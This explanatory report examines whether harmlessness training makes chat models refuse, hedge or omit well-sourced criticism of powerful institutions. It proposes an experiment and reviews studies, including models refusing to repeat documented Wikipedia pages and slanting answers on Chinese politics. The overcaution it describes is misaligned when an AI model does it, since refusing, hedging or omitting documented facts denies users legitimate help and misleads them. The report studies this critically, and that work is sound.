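# Does safety training make AI models suppress well-sourced criticism of powerful institutions?

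## What is being claimed, and what would show it to be true?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to avoid harmful replies, including ones that damage reputations. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for the filters that developers put around such models, and its defamation scenarios include a disclosure of corporate misconduct and an exposé based on anonymous tips.

The worry is that safety training goes too far. A model that has learned to avoid accusations may avoid true ones, even those a court has upheld, while still writing vaguer insults. Governments and large companies would then benefit most, because courts, regulators and newspapers tend to document their conduct most thoroughly.

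### How developers build a chat model

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts each next word well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions.

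Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets out the usual order of post-training. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then rank several of the model's own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, developers adjust the original model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use rankings because harmlessness and tone rarely have a single correct answer. An AI model can do the ranking instead of people, which scales better, but the model being trained may inherit the ranking model's biases.

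Developers use written rules at several points in training. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a procedure in which a model first answers with the relevant safety policy in view, and developers then train it to give the same answer without the policy. Later in training, the reward for a reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a reply that clearly violates the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. Anthropic publishes a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it to produce training data and to rank replies. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and say that over-caution has real downsides,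 so suppressing sound criticism would be a failure by Anthropic's own standards.

Harmlessness training, also called safety tuning, changes the model itself by teaching it to avoid outputs its developer considers harmful. Developers can also add safety classifiers to the finished product. These separate models sort prompts or replies into permitted and harmful categories, and they can block a reply that the chat model has already written.

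### Three statements about an invented company

Tarrowby Chemicals is an invented company that makes paint solvents. Suppose a user wants help with an article about it, and the article contains one of these statements:

- (a) "A court fined Tarrowby for dumping solvent in a river", with a citation to the judgment.
- (b) "In my view Tarrowby is the least honest firm in its industry."
- (c) "Tarrowby's directors bribed inspectors", with no source.

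Statement (a) is sourced criticism, a damaging factual claim with a named source that anyone can check. Statement (b) is unsupported opinion, a negative judgement that gives no facts or source. Statement (c) is an unsupported allegation, a damaging factual claim with no source.

A model, or the system around it, can treat any of them with caution in four ways:

- Refusal declines the task, wholly or in part: "I can't help write accusations against a company."
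- Hedging adds qualifications or balance that make a claim weaker than its evidence warrants: "Some have alleged that Tarrowby may have had environmental issues", when a court has fined it.
- Omission leaves out a relevant documented fact without saying so: a profile of Tarrowby covers its products and profits and never mentions the fine.
- Flagging is the work of a safety classifier: it marks the paragraph about the fine as defamation, whether or not anything then blocks the text.

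Refusal is the easiest of these to count, but researchers still have to decide what qualifies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort replies into full, partial and non-compliance by what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task. It is harder to determine why a model refused. As *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) points out, a model may decline on ethical grounds, because of its guidelines, or because it lacks the knowledge.

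It also matters where a refusal comes from, because a block by a filter outside the model is not evidence about harmlessness training. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) assume that error messages and identical canned replies come from outside filters, and that refusals in the model's own varying words come from fine-tuning. They could only observe the systems from outside.

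Readers can't tell from a reply alone what the model left out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that most other models mentioned, but this method misses anything they all leave out. A more reliable test is to give the model the Tarrowby judgment, ask for a summary, and check whether it mentions the fine.

### The claim in three parts

1. Models treat sourced criticism, such as (a), more cautiously than unsupported opinion, such as (b), or an unsupported allegation, such as (c).
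2. The gap is wider when the target is powerful.
3. Harmlessness training causes the gap.

A model might be just as reluctant to criticize a corner shop as a government ministry, in which case the institution's power would not explain the reluctance. Or it might have learned its caution in pretraining, from the guarded prose of newspapers and company reports, in which case safety training would not be the cause.

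The comparison with (c) also carries more weight than the comparison with (b). Defamation law is generally stricter about false statements of fact than about opinion, so a developer could have a reason, though not a very good one, for a model to be more lenient about (b) than about (a). It is hard to think of any reason for a model to be more lenient about (c), because a citation is what separates a report from a rumour.

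### An experiment that would test it

The experimenter varies whether the criticism has a source, whether the target is powerful or obscure, and whether the model has had harmlessness training.

The Tarrowby statements illustrate the categories but differ in too many ways to be used as a test. Dumping and bribery are different offences, and the word "bribed" might itself trigger a refusal. A matched comparison changes only one feature, so the solvent sentence should appear once with the judgment attached and once without it. Opinions can't be matched as exactly because they assert no event, so an experimenter can only keep the target, task, length and harshness as constant as possible.

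The sourced prompts need to cite real court judgments, because a model that adds "I could not verify this" to a claim about an invented one is right. This makes it harder to compare targets. Researchers usually test for favouritism with prompts that differ only in the named entity or group, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes for refusals, but putting another firm's name into a real judgment makes the statement false. The experimenter would instead have to collect pairs of real cases with similar offences and penalties, one against a large firm and one against a small firm, and average the results over many pairs.

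The model may also know nothing about an obscure target, and could refuse for that reason rather than for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses near-identical prompts in which only the cause of refusal changes, from missing knowledge to safety. A test of criticism can handle the problem more simply by including the text of the judgment in every sourced prompt, whatever the size of the firm.

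One reply per prompt is not enough to show whether a model suppresses criticism. *RAW* (2026) reports that the chat model Vicuna-13b refused an opening message in one conversation and answered the identical message in another.

Someone also has to grade the replies, and AI graders can identify plain refusals. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), their grades closely matched a human expert's on 1,540 replies. Hedging is harder to grade. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) provides a workable rule for finding caveats, which is to count any expression of doubt near a cited source, such as "unverified". But a caveat is hedging only if the evidence does not justify it, and the grader must have read the judgment to decide that.

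### The formula, with invented numbers

Let S be the share of requests with sourced criticism that get a cautious reply, meaning one that refuses, hedges or omits. Let O be the same share for matched requests with unsupported opinion. A subscript 0 marks the model before harmlessness training and a subscript 1 the model after it. The effect of the training on the gap is then

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

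Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Subtracting the change in O removes the training's effect on criticism in general, leaving its effect on sourced criticism in particular. All the figures below are invented.

| Request | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful target, sourced criticism | 6% | 30% | +24 |
| Powerful target, unsupported opinion | 4% | 12% | +8 |
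| Obscure target, sourced criticism | 5% | 16% | +11 |
| Obscure target, unsupported opinion | 3% | 9% | +6 |

For the powerful target, D = 24 − 8 = 16 points. The gap after training is 18 points (30 − 12), but 2 of those points existed before training. For the obscure target, D = 11 − 6 = 5 points. So training widened the gap by 11 points more for the powerful target than for the obscure one, and all three parts of the claim hold.

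If the powerful target's figures before training had been 26% and 8%, the finished model would still behave exactly as it does in the table, with the same 18-point gap. But D would be zero, and harmlessness training would not have caused the gap.

The same calculation works with unsupported allegations in place of opinion. In that case a negative D is the desirable result, because good training should make a model warier of (c) than of (a).

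D measures the effect of harmlessness training only if nothing else that changed between "before" and "after" affects one kind of statement more than the other. Most available models don't meet this condition. Companies rarely disclose what went into their tuned models, which is why the main experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) start from base models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives safety results for separate stages of post-training, so outsiders can see how they changed. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose in the next stage and ended at 3.9%. Each stage used different data with different aims, so a change between two stages cannot be attributed to safety tuning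 alone.

A base model is an awkward "before" in a before-and-after comparison. Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave the same 20 paired tasks to an Olmo 3 base model and its tuned version in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens (word fragments), against 31 for the tuned model, and simple rules for spotting refusals did not work on the base model's replies. The study is about how models react to being tested, but it is still the closest example of the formula in use. From base to tuned model, refusals rose by 33.6 points when the prompt was worded as part of a safety evaluation and by 21.8 points when the wording was neutral, a difference-in-differences of 11.8 points. The same design would work here with "with a source" and "without a source" in place of the two wordings.

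Two of Burnat and Davidson's difficulties would also arise in testing this claim. When they regraded the replies with a safety classifier, it agreed poorly with their first grader for most of the models, because the first grader in effect measured whether the model had helped, while the classifier measured whether the text contained unsafe material. Refusals and safety flags therefore need to be recorded separately. Detecting small effects also takes many prompts. Burnat and Davidson forecast that they would need 884 items to reliably detect a gap that was about 4 points in their pilot.

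A cleaner "before" is possible. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the style of their safety training, which shows that a developer can vary safety training while holding everything else fixed, though both models had some. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes closer to what the claim requires. It describes adding one fixed set of safety data to several existing models, mixed with general instruction data from which the researchers had removed every reply that opened with a refusal. Training the same models on the general data alone would supply the missing "before".

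### Why a high refusal rate is not enough

Li and colleagues gave 16 recent models 200 harmful prompts, and the models complied, fully or partly, only 21% of the time. This result has no bearing on any part of the claim, because the prompts were harmful by design and most of the refusals were presumably what the developers wanted. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice.

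If the prompts had all been sourced criticism of large companies and the models had still refused most of them, that would be alarming and would justify a complaint about over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests. It would not show that safety training makes models suppress this kind of criticism in particular, because the models might refuse opinions and rumours just as often, treat small firms the same way, or have behaved like this before anyone tuned them for safety. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals cited ethical grounds, but this doesn't establish the cause, because the models' explanations are also products of training.

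A low refusal rate would not rule out suppression either, because a model that never refuses can still write the profile of Tarrowby and leave out the fine.

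## What in a model's training and rules could make it avoid accusations?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and neither includes an instruction to hide documented wrongdoing. If safety training has that effect, it is almost certainly a side effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about the company's public rulebook for its models, concedes that the models depart from the rules for several reasons. Training can teach behaviour that contradicts the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

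The main worry is that a model learns the right reply for the wrong reason. A model that refuses a thousand requests for smears during training may learn not to spread lies about people, or it may learn a broader habit of not writing that a named party did something bad. Both habits would earn the same reward, but only a model with the broader one would drop Tarrowby's fine from a profile of the company.

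Several parts of training could produce the broader habit. Each should lead to a different pattern of responses to the three Tarrowby statements: the cited fine (a), the bare insult (b) and the unsourced bribery claim (c). A matched experiment could therefore help identify which parts are responsible.

### Raters who prefer mild answers

Suppose a rater has to rank two replies to a question about a company, Tarrowby. One states that a court fined the company for dumping solvent, and the other that it "has faced questions about its environmental record". Checking the court's judgment might take ten minutes, when the rater may have only two. The mild reply can't be badly wrong, so a rater in a hurry has some reason to pick it. An AI rater that can't open the judgment has the same reason.

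A slight preference could be enough, because training can amplify it. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards, r:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the mild reply over the blunt one 60% of the time, the difference in reward between the two replies is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to earn reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, this training multiplies the odds of the mild reply over the blunt one by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 58. Although raters preferred the blunt reply 40% of the time, a model that used to give each reply half the time would now give the mild one 98% of the time.

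In practice, training usually stops well short of the ideal solution. Raters also like accurate and specific answers, which discourages models from avoiding accusations, and it is unclear whether raters prefer a milder reply at all when the blunt one has a good source.

Even if they do, this would not give the claim much support. A rater who dislikes harshness should mark down the insult (b) and the bribery claim (c) at least as much as the fine (a), and might give (a) some credit for its citation. This dislike would therefore explain general blandness. It would also explain hedging better than refusal, since raters rarely like a refusal best. It would produce the pattern in the claim only if raters disliked a specific, sourced charge more than a vague insult.

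### Refusals learned from examples

Supervised fine-tuning can teach avoidance more directly. Developers collect harmful requests, some of which ask for smears, and train the model to imitate refusals.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested how different kinds of safety examples affect a model. They built 500 training examples from harmful requests that GPT-4o had sorted into hazard categories, including one for disinformation and defamation. In one version of the training, the correct reply to every request was a one-line apology. After this training, two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, complied with none of the plainly harmful requests in a standard test. But they also refused many more harmless requests, and Jin and colleagues think the apologies led them to refuse indiscriminately.

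Other versions of the training had the models reason before replying. Some reasoned from a detailed list of rules, others from one short rule and a few worked cases. The models trained with worked cases did better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering safe ones.

When Jin and colleagues put long lists of rules in the prompt, with no extra training, all three models they tested also became less helpful on safe requests. Harmfulness scores fell from 7.0 to 1.2 for Deepthought-8B but rose slightly, from 0.6 to 2.3, for Llama-3-8B. Jin and colleagues argue that a list of hazards makes a model look for matches. A manager who asks how to "eliminate" jobs at a company may get a refusal because of the verb.

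None of these tests involved criticism of an institution, and the models are small and old by late-2026 standards, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. If the smears in the training data are mostly invented, training should make a model more likely to avoid the bribery claim (c). It should have a smaller effect on the claim about the fine (a) and a still smaller one on the insult (b), which doesn't accuse anyone of a particular act.

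How far refusals extend to well-sourced criticism depends on the rest of the training data. If every accusation in the data gets a refusal, with or without a source, nothing there teaches the model that sources matter. A developer could correct this fairly easily by adding pairs of requests that are identical except that one cites a source, and giving the sourced request a helpful reply.

### Wording instead of meaning

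A model may also learn to refuse requests that contain certain words. *Refuse without Refusal* has the most direct evidence for this. It splits a typical refusal into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. Its experiments fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals.

They then gave the models harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. In one such test, a Llama-3.1-8B model answered 39% of the prompts when trained on the apology followed by the reason, and 71% when trained on the reason alone. For Mistral-7B the figures were 49% and 75%. The grader counted partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures to answer, so the failures include some hedging as well as outright refusals. Training on the reason alone made the Llama model only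 slightly less safe. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

According to the researchers, the model ties the apology to surface features of the prompts because the same apology follows requests about bombs, theft and forged money. A reason that names the forbidden act gives the model something better to learn from. The Llama model answered 80% of the harmless prompts in the same test when the reason named the act, and 66% when it referred only to "this type of request".

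Words such as "bribed", "dumping", "fraud" and "torture" appear both in reports of wrongdoing and in requests for help with it. The fine (a) and the bribery claim (c) each contain such a word, but the insult (b) doesn't. A model that reacts to wording should therefore be more cautious about the two factual statements than about the insult, which is the first half of the claim's first part.

The comparison with (c) is harder to predict. If the two accusations use the same words, adding only a citation should make little difference. But a user who pastes in the whole judgment adds pages of detail about the offence, any of which could trigger a refusal. A model could then treat the documented accusation more cautiously than the rumour, which would look like the strongest evidence for the claim, even if the model had learned nothing about reputations.

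Differences in wording could also make it look as if a model refuses because the target is powerful. Courts and investigators accuse governments of torture and war crimes, but they rarely accuse small shops of either. An experimenter who compared typical accusations against each would find more refusals for governments because those accusations use grimmer words. This is another reason to match the offences as well as the targets.

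### Training for political neutrality

Developers also train models not to take sides. Anthropic has published character traits for Claude, including that it should discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and political parties "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of the company's models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When they were biased, they mostly voiced personal opinions, covered one side more fully than the other, or escalated with charged language.

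A model with this training should be most reluctant to write the insult (b), which is a personal opinion in charged language. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. But a model that won't call Tarrowby dishonest in its own voice may readily help a user say so, so an experiment has to test the two situations separately.

A model should handle the fine (a) better, since it is a matter of record. The danger is that the model has learned to give both sides equal space, when an accurate article about a fine is lopsided because the court found against one party. Such a model may add the company's defence, which is good practice if the company offered one, but the model is hedging if the added paragraph suggests that the fine itself is in dispute.

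I expect the effect to be stronger for governments than for companies, and absent for small shops, because the training is about politics.

Another of Claude's traits is respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". That sentence is about cultural change, and a model would have to apply it too broadly to soften criticism of a ministry or a bank, but training commonly goes wrong in this way.

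Neutrality training differs somewhat from harmlessness training, and its motive may differ too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its work on neutrality as the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't prove that political pressure shaped the training. Because the two kinds of training are distinct, an experiment that removed only the safety data could leave neutrality training as a second source of caution.

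### Classifiers that cannot check a fact

A safety classifier usually can't look up court records, so even when its definition of defamation mentions truth, it has to estimate from the text and its training whether an accusation is true. Definitions of defamation also differ considerably between classifiers.

Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard 3 for other developers to use. Its model card defines defamation as statements that are both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A statement that Tarrowby was fined meets neither condition, because the fine happened and Tarrowby is a company.

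Jin and colleagues wrote a much wider definition for their experiments. It covers content that "spreads false or misleading information or damages the reputation" of individuals, organisations or groups. Because of the second "or", a true report of a fine fits the definition, since it also damages a reputation. The listed examples, such as libel and "corporate defamation", normally imply a falsehood, but a model matching a request against the definition may overlook this.

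Jin and colleagues exempt some tasks, including summaries, educational discussion and historical description. A model following their rules should therefore summarise the Tarrowby judgment on request, but it is much less clear whether it should help write a new exposé based on the judgment. Their separate category for elections covers false or misleading information, but one of its examples is "electoral fraud allegations", with no mention that the allegations must be false. The category could therefore include allegations of documented fraud by a government.

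*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) puts defamation and hate speech in one hazard category. It merges hazards when examples are scarce or when two hazards look alike to a classifier, and these two are both attacks on an identifiable target. The defamation part covers only attacks on "a real, named person".

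| Definition | (a) Cited fine | (b) Insult | (c) Unsourced bribery claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Outside: true, and about a company | Outside: an opinion is not verifiably false | Inside only if someone can show it is false |
| Jin and colleagues | Inside, read literally | Inside, read literally | Inside |
| Cruz Filho and colleagues | Outside: no named person | Outside: no named person | Unclear: real people, but unnamed |

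So the same sentence about the fine is acceptable under two definitions and a hazard under the third. No definition in the table is stricter about (a) than about (c).

A classifier can learn a rule that differs from its written definition. Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts and trained small classifiers to copy those labels, so the classifiers also learn its mistakes. Merging defamation with hate may add another problem. Hate speech and insults share a hostile tone, and a classifier that learns to detect that tone would be more likely to flag the insult (b) than the dry sentence about the fine (a). The classifier also gives one score for both hazards, so its users can't relax the rule on defamation without relaxing the rule on hate.

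Another of their categories, leaks of confidential corporate information, could matter more to journalists. Cruz Filho and colleagues say no public standard includes it. Plenty of sourced criticism of companies starts with a leaked memo, so a classifier could flag the evidence for an accusation even if it allowed the accusation itself.

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama Guard 3 with human judges on 1,132 exchanges with models that can process video. The classifier agreed with the majority of the judges 79.5% of the time. It flagged 12.2% of the replies they considered safe and missed 28.6% of those they considered harmful. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the same classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of 600 harmless English prompts, many of them chosen because they look harmful. Both false-alarm rates cover many kinds of content, so the rate for true accusations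 could be well above or below either of them.

Developers can also use a classifier or similar grader to score replies during training, which builds the grader's errors into the model's behaviour. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe, for example, multiplies helpfulness by safety. In an invented example, a blunt reply about the fine gets 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.6 for safety, because the grader can't tell whether the judgment exists. The product is 0.54. A vague reply gets 0.7 and 0.95, for a product of about 0.67, so training would favour it.

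If the grader could read the judgment and raised the blunt reply's safety score to 0.95, the product would be about 0.86 and the blunt reply would win. A grader should treat (a) and (c) much alike unless it has access to the source, so experimenters could usefully vary that access during training.

### What the developers' own rules require

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It groups its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another value, care, includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

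An overly cautious model could treat that as a reason not to write an article about a fine, because the article could foreseeably lose Tarrowby customers and affect its staff. The values of honesty and human agency are reasons to write it, since OpenAI describes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an earlier, more specific update, made on 18 August, that clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A request that takes the bribery for granted has an unsupported premise, unlike one that cites a judgment. The update therefore rightly calls for more caution about (c) than about (a).

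The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with older versions and found it similar in philosophy and practice, so the older versions are still worth reading. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model might make. This example is about inaccurate information, so it does not cover a true report about a company. However, one of the suggested remedies is to express uncertainty, which is sensible for the bribery claim but becomes hedging if the model applies it to a court's verdict.

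The same version names three goals for OpenAI, one of which is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI explained in its March 2026 essay that such goals should help to resolve ambiguous cases but are not instructions to the model. Whether to make a damaging statement about a rich company might look ambiguous, and the goal of protecting OpenAI then favours caution. The 2025 version also tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict.

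Other OpenAI rules protect criticism. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists several from the February 2025 version: take an objective point of view, treat no topic as off limits outside the safety rules, and comply with requests to transform sensitive content. Summarising a damning judgment is such a transformation. In an example from the March 2026 essay, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. By the same standard, a user who wants to write about Tarrowby's fine shouldn't have to defend the project first.

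Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al., 21 January 2026) tells Claude to hold back its own opinions on questions where informed people disagree about values, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Claude may weigh legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. If Claude would help with a critical news story about another firm, it should also help with one about Anthropic.

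In its 2025 policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google tells the model to avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Accurately reporting a fine that is on record does not break this rule. In a July 2025 version of its published instructions for the chatbot Grok, xAI told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Requiring substantiation was the right condition for separating (a) from (c), but it did not make Grok careful. Grok posted antisemitic remarks within days, and xAI removed the line.

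In their written rules, then, these companies mostly want the opposite of what the claim describes. That makes the training that turns rules into behaviour a more likely cause of any suppression. OpenAI's move from detailed guidance towards broad values might help, judging by the results Jin and colleagues got with short rules and worked cases. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, which would include a court-recorded offence that a company still denies.

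### Explanations that do not involve safety training

Pretraining could make a model cautious about accusing powerful institutions. Large companies publish far more about themselves than courts publish about them, and state-run media can skew the training text towards governments in the same way. A base model trained on such text should mostly hedge or leave accusations out. It would seldom apologise and refuse, because ordinary prose contains few refusals.

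A developer's fear of lawsuits could also make its model avoid accusations. A developer worried about defamation should be strictest about the bribery claim (c), less strict about the cited fine (a), and least strict about the insult (b). It should also be more careful with targets that sue than with targets that are merely large. But safety training could still be the mechanism even if the motive is legal. The third part of the claim holds if lawyers' concerns shape the model's training examples, but not if they lead to a filter that blocks certain names.

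Businesses can also directly instruct a model to avoid accusations. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, and businesses that build products on OpenAI's models outrank the people who use those products. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so OpenAI lets an explicit instruction from such a business override them. Tarrowby could build a customer-service bot and tell it not to discuss court cases. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover products built by other companies.

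Commercial instructions are the easiest of these explanations to check. If they are the cause, the model should avoid all three kinds of statement against one named company, and this avoidance should disappear when a tester asks the same model the same question without the instruction.

Separating the effects of safety training from those of pretraining takes more work, and no published study appears to have compared a base model with its safety-tuned version on criticism of institutions. Such a study could use the recipe in *Refuse without Refusal*, which needs only 1,280 training examples per model, but the test prompts would have to be about court judgments instead of balloons.

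## Do models treat documented criticism more cautiously than unsupported opinion?

Without a matched experiment, we can only compare two kinds of study. Several teams have given models documented material, or asked about well-documented people and events, and recorded what the models refused, softened or left out. Other researchers have asked models for unsupported negative opinions about institutions. The models handled the documented material much more readily than they gave the opinions, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence.

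### Repeating Wikipedia pages

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests on documented text in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that China's censors often block. For each topic they collected up to ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 different pages in total. Every two weeks their system, AI Watchman, pasted each page after the words "repeat after me:" and recorded whether the model copied it out. The system also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that developers can use to screen text.

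Copying doesn't require a model to decide whether an accusation is true or find words for it, and Wikipedia's neutral tone gives it few other reasons to refuse. But a model may also refuse to copy long texts for reasons unrelated to criticism, such as copyright. The summer 2025 refusal rates could therefore be lower or higher than a user would encounter when asking for help with the same material.

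| System | All pages | Topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek's refusals clustered on Chinese politics. Many were an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a filter outside the model produced them, so they are weak evidence about the effects of harmlessness training.

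GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians, with Joe Biden first and Donald Trump second. It cited the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals. Excluding those, it refused about 1.2% of pages, which is close to GPT-5's rate. But length may not have been the real obstacle. GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing the long page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", yet by early September 2025 it had copied out longer pages more than 380 times.

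Violence accounted for 81.5% of what the moderation endpoint flagged. It flagged text about human rights violations in Turkmenistan, the sexual misconduct allegations against the musician Sean Combs, and the car crash that killed Biden's first wife and daughter. The passage about the crash criticises nobody, so the classifier was evidently responding to the violence rather than to an accusation. This still puts documented criticism at a disadvantage compared with insults, because reports of abuse have to mention violence.

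### The reasons the models gave

Dai and colleagues sorted the models' explanations into four kinds, including length and content policy. For example, GPT-5 declined on content policy grounds to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes, because the page contained derogatory ones.

The third was a worry about spreading unverified information. In one reply, the model turned down the page "Tech bro", which has a section on the political influence of technology executives, because the page made recent claims about real people that the model couldn't verify.

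The fourth was legal risk, which came up far more often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1. The page "Weinstein effect" names people accused of sexual harassment or assault in the wave of allegations that followed reporting on the film producer Harvey Weinstein. A model refused to repeat the page because the allegations "could be defamatory". Instead, it offered a neutral overview or help checking specific claims against reputable sources.

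The Weinstein refusal is the closest match in these studies to the claimed behaviour. The page names powerful people and summarises published accusations, and the model gave their reputations as its reason for refusing. Such refusals can't have been common, because GPT-5 refused about 37 of the 3,121 pages in a typical run, for all reasons combined.

The responses can also be read more charitably, because the prompt was just "repeat after me:" and the text, with no mention of Wikipedia. A model that didn't recognise the page would have seen a list of accusations against real people from an unknown author. That makes the request closer to the unsourced bribery claim about Tarrowby (c) than to the cited fine (a), and offering to check such claims against good sources is a sensible response. The test therefore shows how models treat documented material, but not whether citing a source makes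 them less cautious.

The models' stated reasons for objecting are also unreliable. Dai and colleagues doubt them because the models copied out many comparable pages about public figures and recent events without objecting.

### Refusals that come and go

Some refusal rates changed within weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of pages about Israel did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject. Dai and colleagues note that the war in Gaza was in the news in August and Texas was passing a bill on abortion pills in September, but they can't connect either event to the models.

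The percentages exaggerate the changes because each topic had at most ten pages. The jump on Israel was four pages or fewer, and GPT-5's jump on abortion was two. To check that the change on abortion was real, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused outright 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although that page had caused no problems in the regular runs. It completed the request for a control page, "Skilled worker", every time.

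The increase on abortion was probably real, but the data are noisy because each page was tried only once every two weeks. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the pages at some times and repeated them at others.

The GPT-5 refusals on abortion cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages" in one page and dangerous procedural details in another, so they too were unrelated to anyone's reputation.

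AI Watchman's headline rates understate non-compliance because they leave out evasive replies that weren't counted as refusals. GPT-5 sometimes offered a version with the graphic parts removed. In other replies, the model agreed to copy the whole text but stopped partway and asked whether to continue. When given a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China".

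Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government fell from 25% to zero across three generations of one model family, while the slant of the answers towards the official account rose to its maximum. An auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded a steady improvement and missed the growing slant.

### What models leave out about politicians

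Noels and colleagues looked for omissions as well as refusals. They prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and other political figures, in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals, but the rate varied widely between models. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 0.2% of requests and GPT-4o refused 0.4%. The Russian model GigaChat refused a third of requests in Russian, nearly always with a canned message. Gemini with its default filters refused 4.6% of requests in English, and almost all of those refusals were error messages from the filters.

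To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had another model read each description and note which internationally recognised crimes it linked to the person. If at least 80% of the models mentioned that someone had committed a particular crime, the researchers recorded an omission for any model that didn't. They did the same for praise, meaning a statement that the person had fought against such a crime.

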